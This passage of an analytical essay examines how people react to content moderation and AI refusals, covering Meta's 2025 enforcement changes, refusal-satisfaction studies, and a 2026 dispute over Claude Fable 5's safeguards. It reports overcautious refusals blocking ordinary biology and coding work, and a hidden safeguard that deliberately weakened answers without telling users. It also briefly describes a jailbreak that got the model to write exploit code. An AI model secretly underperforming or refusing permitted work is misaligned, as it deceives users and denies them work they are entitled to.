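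But the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). The table shows how common each kind of abuse was, based on those totals.

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
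| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

As a share of comments, threats rose by about two-thirds and hate by about 70%. Those increases are serious but far smaller than the fourfold rise in the headlines. Harassment did not rise as a share of comments. For a politician reading the comments, the number of threats matters more than the percentage.

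The comparison can't show that weaker enforcement caused the rise. A new president had taken office, and Meta had also started recommending more political content, so these politicians probably reached more people who disliked them. The AI models were about 79% accurate, which could produce a lot of error when only around one comment in a hundred is abusive. Meta questioned the conclusions and said that hate speech had remained stable during 2025, according to its own data. Both findings could be right, since members of Congress receive only a tiny fraction of all comments on Facebook.

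Nobody can tell from these data whether fewer mistakes made people more willing to follow Meta's rules, because the company weakened its enforcement at the same time. Meta cut its errors in the United States by three quarters, so if wrongful removals had been driving people to break rules, behaviour should have improved. Nothing in the figures suggests that it did, but weaker enforcement would tend to make behaviour worse and could have hidden any improvement.

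### Whether errors caused the retreat or excused it

There are good reasons to think the errors mattered. They were numerous, Clegg had acknowledged them before Zuckerberg's announcement, and several of the changes were sensible ways to reduce them, such as raising the threshold for removal to cut false positives. Concern about the errors was also not limited to Trump's supporters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated systems had made many kinds of mistakes, and mentioned reports that some had censored LGBTQ+ content. EFF (2025) was otherwise wary of how evenly Meta would apply the change.

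Errors alone don't explain the timing. Platforms had been removing harmless posts for years, and Meta acted just before the inauguration of a president whose party had long accused it of censorship. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) complained that governments and established media had pushed for more and more censorship, and called much of this "clearly political". Platformer presented Meta's move as a concession to the right in *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025).

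Errors also don't explain everything Meta changed. It replaced its independent fact-checkers with notes written by users and began recommending more political content, and neither change makes a classifier more accurate. If Meta had only wanted fewer mistakes, it could have adjusted its thresholds without making these other changes.

Politics probably decided when Meta cut back moderation and how far, while the errors made the cutbacks easy to defend. Zuckerberg could point to millions of people who had lost harmless posts rather than argue that harassment was acceptable, and even critics of his motives had to agree that the mistakes were real. Without private company records, nobody can say whether he would have done the same if the error rate had been 1%.

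When safeguards often block harmless questions, a company or government that already wants to weaken them for other reasons can cite this as a respectable justification. It may then weaken far more than the safeguards that were blocking harmless questions. This may be a more realistic danger for AI safety than disobedient users.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI model's refusal may hurt less than the removal of a post, except when it interrupts hours of work. Posts are public speech, written for other people to read, and some of Jhaver's respondents were embarrassed by a removal or felt that the community hadn't appreciated their work. A company that refuses a request is declining to provide a private service, and nobody else need know about it. Reddit users who had spent longer on a post also thought its removal less fair, and most prompts take seconds to write.

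People also attach political importance to public speech. A government that pressures Facebook to delete criticism clearly threatens democracy, and users may see any removal as a similar threat. Few would see an AI model's refusal to discuss bleach as censorship, though a refusal to write a protest flyer comes closer.

The two groups of users differ even more. Meta estimated that 80% to 90% of the content it was removing in late 2024 did break its rules. For AI safeguards against rare dangers, the proportions can be reversed, as in the earlier example in which 99% of blocked biology requests came from innocent people. When deletion improves behaviour on Facebook, it is mostly because people who wrote something hostile learn to stop, whereas an innocent biologist has no bad behaviour to correct. None of these studies compared people whose posts moderators had rightly removed with people whose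 posts they had wrongly removed, and those wrongly moderated users matter most for AI.

Explaining a refusal may also help users evade the rule. When r/science moderators tell a user that her title was misleading, she writes a better one because she needs their approval to post. A chatbot user wants to get past the refusal, so if she learns which phrase caused it, she may remove the phrase and keep the question.

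Katsaros and colleagues give a reason why fair procedures may work less well for private companies than for the police and courts. People care about fair treatment partly because it shows them that they belong to a group, and they care more about results when they deal with outsiders. A Reddit community can be such a group, with its own jokes and customs. A person alone with a chatbot has no fellow members whose respect she could lose. She can also leave more easily, since she doesn't have to persuade her friends to move with her.

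## How people react to AI refusals and AI use rules

Research on police, courts and social media can only suggest how people will respond when an AI model refuses a request. Some studies have looked at AI refusals directly, but most measure satisfaction, which is easier to record than legitimacy or compliance. Satisfaction and legitimacy can differ, because a refusal can annoy someone who still thinks the company had the right to make it.

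### How much people dislike refusals

On Chatbot Arena, a public testing site, people type a question, read replies from two AI models and vote for the better one or for a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these votes and trained a classifier to find the refusals. The classifier separated ethical refusals, made for reasons of safety, law or decency, from technical ones, such as a reply that the model couldn't look up the current gold price.

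| Type of reply | Share of all votes won | Share won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse partly because they seem judgmental, which may be true. The two kinds of refusal are also compared with different kinds of answers. When one model refuses because it can't look up the gold price, the other model's answer may be out of date or invented, so the refusal is sometimes the better reply. But when one model refuses to write a rude joke, the other usually writes it.

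People tend to be more satisfied with a wrong answer than with a refusal. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, about half of the AI system's answers were false. People rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, but they were still more satisfied with a false answer than with no answer. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was about 1.9 points higher for answers, true and false combined, than for refusals, but only about 0.75 points higher for true answers than for false ones.

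User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to how strict safeguards should be. A company that trained its models only to please people would teach the models to guess when they didn't know the answer, and probably to answer dangerous questions.

### Whether a dangerous request makes a refusal acceptable

People might mind a refusal less when the request is dangerous. Pasch took the questions that AI models had refused on ethical grounds and ran them through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only 30% of them. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43% on the flagged questions, and won 7% and lost 55% on the others.

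The difference is in the direction an AI company would hope for, but it is small, and some of it may not reflect approval. When a question is plainly dangerous, the other model will probably refuse too, so people have no real answer to prefer over the refusal. Ties were more common on flagged questions (45% against 38%), which fits this explanation.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the user's purpose by giving 480 Americans a role to imagine before each question. For example, when the question asked for interesting experiments with household chemicals, the harmless role was a science teacher planning a safe lesson, and the malicious role was someone who wanted to cause dangerous reactions at home. Each person judged four exchanges with harmless purposes and four with malicious ones, for a total of 3,840 judgments.

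People preferred full answers whichever role they were playing. Their purpose explained almost none of the variation in how satisfied they were.

Zheng and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how people would react if a chatbot helped a criminal do something as dangerous as making a nerve agent, because all the questions were mild, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" The malicious person asking about diet wanted to write a misleading advertisement, and a correct answer would hardly have helped. The researchers also couldn't check whether people stayed in their roles, and a law-abiding person pretending to be an arsonist may keep judging the chatbot as herself.

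People seem to judge the refusal of a dual-use question mainly by how the question looks. A question about household chemicals looks harmless, even if a few of the people who ask it intend harm. A company that refuses to answer because of those few should expect nearly everyone to think it made a mistake.

### What makes a refusal easier to take

The wording of a refusal strongly affects how people react to it. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one about technical limits and one about policy restrictions. People found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful and appropriate. They generally liked replies that steered them towards something else.

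Zheng and colleagues compared a similar set of styles and added a partial answer, which discusses the subject in general terms but omits anything the user could act on. The table shows how much people's ratings of each style differed from their ratings of a full answer, on seven-point scales.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethically appropriate | Likely to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
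| Flat refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.36 | −2.98 |
| Refusal with an offer of related help | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.71 | −2.25 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.45 | −2.19 |
| Partial answer | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.62 | −1.21 |

Giving a reason for a refusal removed less than a quarter of the dissatisfaction that a flat refusal caused, while a partial answer removed more than half. Explaining helped more on the ethical question than on satisfaction, so a reason may do more to justify a refusal than to reduce dissatisfaction with it.

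The chatbot in this experiment never said that its partial answers left anything out, which raises a problem of honesty. People still rated these answers slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason. They noticed that they hadn't got everything they asked for, but they may not have realised that the chatbot had left things out on purpose. A biologist who later found out might rate the answers very differently.

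An explanation also seems to lose its effect if people hear it too often. When Nahar and colleagues' system refused two questions out of 18, giving a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of five. When it refused four, the same reasons raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase that could be due to chance.

The brief reasons given were that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. People who met two refusals saw each reason once, while people who met four saw each twice. The people who met four may have tired of the repetition, or four refusals may have been too many for any explanation to help. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. Users might lose patience sooner with safety refusals than with these refusals for lack of information, because they suspect that the model could answer.

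False reasons can also do harm. The models that Dai and colleagues tested occasionally refused to repeat a text on the dubious grounds that doing so wasn't practical. Someone who catches a chatbot giving a false reason may trust its next explanation less than she would have trusted a refusal with no explanation.

### How models now refuse

Developers have a reason to avoid flat and judgmental refusals if people dislike them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how models word their refusals by sending 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models declined 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% described the request as harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong, 23% gave no reason, and only 6% gave the model's own rules as the reason.

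OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Across all 16 models, 55% of refusals included a suggestion for another topic or task, and 39% included a safer alternative that the model had already provided.

The moral tone is easy to defend for these requests, one of which asked where to stab someone to cause the most damage, but harder to defend when the person may be in distress. About 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm still described the request as wrong. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) argues for treating refusals in mental health conversations as experiences that develop over time. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for an hour may take a rebuke much harder than someone who has just opened the app.

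A model that has learned to tell users their requests are wrong may use the same tone when it refuses an innocent user, but Li and colleagues didn't test harmless requests or ask users what they thought.

A refusal that blames the rules, such as "my guidelines don't allow this", would be more polite than one that accuses the user, but it could make the user resent the guidelines. A company may therefore have to choose between insulting the user and damaging the reputation of its rules. An experiment could test this by giving people both versions and then asking what they think of the company's other restrictions.

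Models may refuse in unpopular ways partly because of how they are trained. Developers often use a reward model, a separate AI system that scores the main model's replies, and train the main model to produce higher-scoring ones. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models and found that they often ranked partial answers last, although people preferred partial answers to every kind of open refusal.

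### When the wrong people get refused

Zheng and colleagues' experiment comes closer than the others to testing arbitrary refusals. For half of the participants, the chatbots answered everyone with a harmless purpose and refused everyone with a malicious one. For the other half, the chatbots did the reverse, so the science teacher was refused and the person planning dangerous reactions got full instructions for household experiments. Each participant received four answers and four refusals, so any difference between the two groups came from who was refused, not how often.

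People whose chatbots mixed up whom to refuse and whom to answer rated the replies as less ethically appropriate, but only by 0.38 points out of seven. A flat refusal lowered the same rating by 2.36 points. Judging by these ratings, people cared much more about getting an answer than about whether the chatbot had refused the right person, which supports the view that complaints about fairness are largely about results.

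The analysis treated all 3,840 ratings as independent, even though each person gave eight of them, which makes a small difference look more certain than it is. More importantly, the comparison is better evidence about accuracy than about consistency, because the backwards chatbots consistently followed a perverse rule. Each chatbot also handled only two questions, so nobody could see it treat the same question in two ways.

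Evidence on inconsistency comes from users' complaints. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Lan Gao and colleagues (2025) studied the published policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about how the tools moderate content. According to the University of Chicago, where the researchers work, users reported generic explanations, slow appeals, and different results for identical requests, apparently depending on luck or on which account sent them. The tools blocked violence in novelists' historical fiction and words with more than one meaning in artists' requests.

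Tests of models have found real instability of this kind, so these users weren't necessarily imagining it. But people who post about moderation usually have a grievance, and the posts can't show how many users share it. Users also generally said that the tools blocked plainly malicious content well and that they were glad of it, so people who complain about a filter can still support the rule behind it.

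### What people think AI should refuse

Some restrictions will seem senseless to users because they disagree with the rule, even if the company applies it evenly. At the end of their study, Zheng and colleagues asked participants, "What kind of content or requests do you believe chatbots should refuse to fulfill?" Participants could select any of four categories (offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, privacy violations and false information), and support varied by category.

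The categories were broad. "Dangerous or sensitive topics" covered illegal activities, physical harm and pornography, so someone who wanted chatbots to refuse to help with bomb-making but allow erotica could not say so. Answers to such a question will hide how much people disagree about the hard cases, as well as exaggerating their agreement on the easy ones.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (27 August 2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person saw between five and 20 specific prompts, ranked four possible replies to each one and explained their choices, without reading the company's Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Spec, to see how often the two sets of rankings agreed.

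Overall agreement was about 80%. It was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The Oversight Board and other auditors have found that models behave unevenly on at least the political topics. Users may therefore meet the most inconsistent refusals on the topics where they are least likely to accept the rule.

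The 80% figure seems to count pairs of replies, since OpenAI mentions "pairwise preferences". If so, random guessing would score 50%. The model that applied the Spec had earlier training on human preferences, which may have raised the figure. But OpenAI deliberately chose prompts on which reasonable people differ, so agreement on clear-cut dangers is probably higher. Participants also judged each reply in isolation, so someone who ranked an erotic story highly didn't have to consider that children might use the same product.

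OpenAI says one of its main goals was to shape models in a more legitimate way, and it changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. But it measured whether people agreed with the rules, not whether they thought the company had a right to set them. Tyler's theory would predict some benefit from giving people a say. That benefit may not reach the many users who have never heard of the exercise, and OpenAI concedes that a process with so many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy.

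Rankings also don't show how strongly people feel. A later post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes participants scoring criteria for good and bad replies from 0 to 10 by how much they cared about each one. Such scores could help a company distinguish rules that people mildly dislike from rules they find offensive, which the moral conviction research suggests would do far more damage.

People who review generative AI apps tend to want fewer restrictions. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), 55% of app reviews about content policies were negative and 28% were positive. About 23% of users complained that they couldn't write mature or violent stories, while 6% said the apps failed to block inappropriate material. This imbalance is unsurprising because people harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot, such as stalking victims, usually aren't the ones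 reviewing the app.

Some professionals see no need for AI content filters because they already filter their own work. Comedy writers interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) wanted help with dark humour, sexual material and offensive jokes, which they would then tone down or throw away. One said that "a writer is going to moderate themselves". To that writer, a refusal blocks a draft that no audience would have heard, but the AI company sees the request for an offensive joke and can't see the editing that follows.

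### Whether refusals affect views of AI rules in general

Most of these studies asked people about the chatbot they had just used or its reply. Researchers have to ask about something else to detect spillover.

After the 18 questions, Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate statements about AI refusals in general, such as "I see it as a sign of failure when AI systems refuse to answer." People whose system had explained its refusals viewed AI refusals less negatively than people whose system hadn't. So a few minutes with one system affected what people said about other systems, at least straight afterwards.

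Overall, people who had met four refusals were no more negative about AI refusals than people who had met two, except among those who especially dislike uncertainty. This suggests that irritation doesn't build up steadily with each refusal. However, the gap between two and four may have been too small to matter, and Nahar and colleagues describe this part of the study as exploratory.

The refusals also had little effect on people's overall ratings of the system, which covered its competence, its trustworthiness and whether they would use it again. These ratings barely differed among the five groups, even though people gave individual refusals very low marks. People also did not think a system that sometimes refused was more careful, since they rated its other answers no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. People who strongly prefer definite answers were again the exception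 and rated the refusing systems lower.

This counts against the idea that every refusal reduces trust, but the systems in the experiment also gave many false answers, a bigger fault than refusing, so participants may hardly have noticed two or four refusals. Refusals might stand out more to users of a leading model, which is usually right.

Zheng and colleagues' final question could have provided a better test. After half of the participants had seen chatbots refuse the wrong people, the researchers asked all participants which categories of request chatbots should refuse. If the first half had ticked fewer categories than the others, this would have suggested that refusing the wrong people weakens support for safety rules in general. The paper reports only the combined answers, so it doesn't settle the matter, but the comparison would need no new participants.

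### Whether people leave or hold back

A user who finds a chatbot's restrictions unreasonable can go to a competitor. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a flat refusal lowered people's stated willingness to use the chatbot again by about three points out of seven. Nahar and colleagues asked about future use at the end of a session, as part of their overall rating, and found no such drop. The timing probably explains much of the difference, because people are annoyed right after a refusal but have more to judge the chatbot by after 18 replies.

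Neither figure shows how many people switch to another company. The Chatbot Arena votes record choices instead of intentions, and an ordinary answer nearly always beat an ethical refusal or tied with it. But voters had both replies on the screen and could pick the answer without giving anything up. Switching companies may mean paying for a second subscription and losing saved conversations, so many fewer people will switch over one refusal. Many will ask the refused question elsewhere and come back for everything else, which evades the safeguard but doesn't mean they have rejected the company.

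Rules that seem arbitrary may also lead users to avoid an AI tool. One Reddit user in Gao and colleagues' study wrote, "I just find myself afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings," and added that they did not use the tool as a result. The user seems to have overcomplied rather than disobeyed, avoiding even permitted uses because the rule's limits were unclear.

That kind of caution does almost nothing for safety. Someone who gives up on a battle scene in a novel has prevented no harm, and a person determined to cause harm is unlikely to be so cautious. Yet a company that looked only at rule-breaking would count the writer as a success. To assess the drawbacks of an unpredictable rule, researchers need to count the permitted uses people abandon as well as the forbidden ones they attempt.

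### Why people break AI rules at work and at school

Employers and schools set their own AI rules, and people can break these much more easily than they can defeat a classifier. A paralegal whose firm bans chatbots can still paste a contract into one on her phone. She may do it because the approved method takes two hours or because she thinks the ban is stupid. Only the second reason has much to do with arbitrariness, but a survey of staff who use AI against the rules will count both.

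People's explanations for breaking an AI use rule are less informative than they seem, because someone who broke the rule to save time has an incentive to call it senseless afterwards. Researchers would learn more by changing the rule or the work and observing what people do.

Suppose a law firm forbids staff to put client documents into any AI tool, and 40 of its 100 paralegals ignore the ban. To find out why, the firm could randomly divide them into four groups. One group would learn the reason for the ban, perhaps that the firm has promised its clients confidentiality. Another would get a secure AI tool as quick as the forbidden one. A third would get both, and the fourth would get neither. If the explanation alone cut violations sharply, many paralegals had probably been ignoring the rule because they saw no point in it. If only the tool made a difference, convenience was the likelier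 cause.

The motives will often combine, as they did for the employees in *The Compliance Budget*. In the law firm, the explanation might persuade people to accept ten minutes of extra work but not two hours. Such a result would mean that the reason mattered, but only up to a certain amount of extra work.

Students may not know what the rule on AI use is. One lecturer may allow AI for outlining an essay while another forbids it, and a university policy may simply refer students to whoever is teaching them. A student who assumes the first lecturer's rule applies in the second lecturer's course may break the second rule without meaning to. Researchers studying students therefore need to establish what they believed the rule was before assessing whether they followed it.

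Conflicting course rules already exist, so they would also make a good test of the effects of inconsistency. Within a course that has a clear and well-explained AI policy, researchers could compare students whose other lecturers all have similar policies with students whose other lecturers contradict one another. If the second group hid more of their AI use in that course, contradictions elsewhere might have weakened the effect of its policy. Students choose many of their courses, however, so the researchers would need compulsory courses or random assignment to teaching groups.

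AI models can make a bad workplace or school rule more irritating. Li and colleagues mention research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get around rules whether the rules are just, unjust or absurd. For example, a chatbot may refuse to tell a student how to avoid a pointless formatting requirement. She then has reason to resent both the school and the AI company, which has used its own credibility to support a rule it didn't write.

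The reverse effect, in which a chatbot's silly refusals make people careless about their employer's AI rules, requires more steps. The paralegal would have to blame AI rules in general for what one company's model did, and then apply that opinion to a ban that protects her firm's clients. She is more likely to do this if she sees a chatbot's refusal and a confidentiality policy as similar. Researchers could ask people whether they see them that way.

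## The dispute over Claude Fable 5's safeguards in 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with visible safeguards that caught many harmless questions and a hidden one that affected very few. These restrictions looked arbitrary to users. AI researchers were much angrier about the hidden one, and within about two days Anthropic agreed to make it visible. On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model. The government gave no detailed reasons, and its order looked arbitrary to the company.

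### What users met at launch

In April, Anthropic gave an earlier model of this class only to selected organisations that defend or run important software, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was the first model of this class released to the general public. In its launch post, Anthropic named three areas in which Opus 4.8 would answer instead of Fable 5: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model).

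Anthropic openly chose a crude rule for biology, sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, and it was no longer sure that this was enough. In one test, the underlying model predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

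Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but the rate varied widely by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives results from independent testers. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93% to 56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

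Because the figure of under 5% is an average, a novelist could use Fable 5 all day without meeting a restriction while a biologist could hardly use it for her work.

Even the visible fallbacks could be hard to notice. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to see which model had replied. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 had to turn the fallback on; otherwise, they got an outright refusal.

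### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic described a fourth safeguard in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety, but didn't mention it in the launch post. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that when Fable 5 detected a request related to building cutting-edge AI models, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

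Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the passage in full. Anthropic listed three methods: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal calculations, and slightly retraining the model. It said it worried that other developers would use Claude to build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. The terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic expected some developers to ignore the ban, so it added what Lessig would call a lock.

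Criticism began within hours. Lambert called the policy "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that research on cancer and Alzheimer's also involves AI development. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly raised the status of the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. If he was right, one company's treatment of 0.03% of its traffic damaged the reputation of the whole AI safety field.

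But Ball was describing the argument's standing, and he didn't say that he now believed it or that anyone would stop following safety rules. The argument already had supporters. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. People who agreed with Sacks could treat the hidden safeguard as confirmation. Developers had also complained earlier in the year that Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code and made it worse, so some users were already inclined to suspect secret downgrades.

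Other prominent users were calmer. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, focused more on how far Fable 5 outperformed other public models than on its restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but said its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy".

### The reversal

Anthropic soon apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests about AI development would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like those about biology.

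Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation to developers. The company said that a visible safeguard has to withstand probing, which takes time to get right, while a hidden one could be narrower and let Anthropic ship the model quickly with very few false positives. It warned that users might now see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

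Anthropic had therefore agreed to replace a narrow secret restriction with one that was open and probably broader. If the hidden version weakened 300 answers in a million and the visible version flags 900 requests, another 600 requests now go to a weaker model, but everyone who sends one of the million requests can find out which model answered. That may well be a good trade, but most of the people it disadvantages, such as a student whose coursework resembles frontier research, did not demand it.

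The reversal counts against the view that user acceptance matters little. The safeguard could weaken an answer whether or not the user agreed, but Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days of public criticism. The company may have been unusually sensitive to bad publicity, since it had filed confidentially for a public share offering just over a week before the launch. It also gave up only the concealment, and requests about frontier AI development still triggered a safeguard.

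### Why the rarer restriction caused more anger

Anthropic reported that the visible safeguards affected up to 5% of sessions and the hidden one affected 0.03% of traffic. These rates use different units, so they can't be compared directly. If a typical session had 20 requests and each affected session had one fallback, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of requests, about eight times the hidden rate. The visible restrictions were probably much more common, but not necessarily by a factor of more than 160, the ratio of the raw percentages.

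Concealment is an obvious explanation for the difference in anger, but the restrictions differed in other ways too.

| | Visible safeguards | Hidden safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| What the user saw | A notice that a weaker model had answered | Nothing |
| Where Anthropic announced it | The launch post | The system card |
| Main danger it cited | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Rivals building powerful AI without adequate safeguards |
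| Who lost most | Biologists and security specialists | AI researchers |
| Possible benefit to Anthropic's business | Little, apart from the distillation filter | Slower competitors |

Lambert's response helps separate these explanations, because he discussed both kinds. He thought the visible cybersecurity and biology filters could be frustrating, but that Anthropic was within its rights to use them and "intellectually consistent" in doing so. He asked why the company hadn't used the same kind of open classifier for AI research. He wrote that the difference in treatment cast doubt on its safety policies as a whole, which would have been easier to support if they had all taken one form.

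This is a clear example of one restriction damaging someone's opinion of other restrictions, and inconsistency was part of his complaint. But he also thought the hidden safeguard was mostly about protecting Anthropic's competitive position, and consistency alone would not answer that objection. Willison also objected to the rule itself. He welcomed Anthropic's agreement to make it visible but wanted the company to drop restrictions on AI development entirely.

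The pattern broadly fits Tyler's theory. People joked and grumbled about an open restriction that often got in their way, but accused the company of bad faith over a secret one that hardly affected anyone. Any AI researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 could now suspect the hidden safeguard, so 0.03% is a poor measure of how many people had reason to worry.

The best-known critics were a small group of experts with large audiences, and several worked in the field that the hidden safeguard restricted. Biologists may have been just as angry about losing most of the model's help but less visible because they had fewer followers. The critics' posts also don't show whether anyone later failed to comply, for example by lying about their purpose, jailbreaking the cybersecurity filter or ignoring an employer's AI policy.

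Lambert reported that the episode had motivated his peers who build open models, which people can run and modify themselves. If that motivation lasted, a safeguard meant to slow the spread of powerful AI could help speed it up. But he was writing on launch day about people who already preferred open models, and he builds them too.

Researchers could test the effect of concealment by telling one group about a restriction on virology and another about a restriction on AI research, with half of each group also told that the company hides the restriction. They could then ask everyone whether they support a third restriction, such as the one on malware. If secrecy lowered support for the malware rule in both groups, it would be harder to dismiss the anger at Anthropic as AI researchers defending their own work.

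### An order without detailed reasons

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone.

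Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood from officials that they had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. It wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

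Anthropic's own users had wanted similar things from it earlier that week. A biologist could also have complained that she didn't know the exact criteria, that her request was harmless, and that other models would answer it.

A senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. His testimony addresses legal authority, but a lawful order can still look arbitrary to the people it binds. Officials could defend some secrecy on the same grounds as AI companies do.

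Without a full explanation of the order, people came up with their own, as social media users do when content is removed without a stated reason. Ball couldn't tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was just extremely hawkish about national security. Some saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its product was.

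The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW, so a grudge against Anthropic is a less complete explanation of its actions. However, a request to limit a launch is milder than an order that shuts down a model already in use.

Anthropic obeyed the order at once while insisting that it was mistaken. Its chief executive had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The threat of legal penalties explains this difference better than respect for the government's judgment does. Although the company considered the order unfair, it promised after the standoff to cooperate more closely, including by letting officials test future models before release.

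That is some evidence against a simple version of Tyler's theory, but we can infer little from it about chatbot users. Anthropic relied on federal contracts, planned to sell shares, and knew that the government could shut its models down again, while a student who resents a refusal faces no comparable pressure.

### How overbreadth made a harmless answer look like a breach

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account when the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

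According to Anthropic, the researchers had only bypassed the safeguard's outer margin, which blocks requests that are probably harmless. Defenders of broad filters can count this as a success, because the researchers found nothing that weaker models couldn't provide.

But the margin also helped create the crisis. Because Anthropic had forbidden Fable 5 from doing this routine security work, people could call its answers a jailbreak, and the answers looked like proof that the safeguards had failed. Outsiders can much more easily see that someone got around a block than judge whether the block mattered. A broad filter annoys harmless users and also gives people more ways to make the safeguards look ineffective.

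This depends on Anthropic's description of the jailbreak, and the company had an interest in playing it down. It did report that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Before the launch, outside testers had found no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities), although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

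Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The company admitted that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Programmers therefore faced a stricter filter because of a technique that, by the company's own account, had exposed no special danger. The announcement explained the change, but users who had not read it would have seen a debugging request work in June and trigger a fallback in July for no apparent reason.

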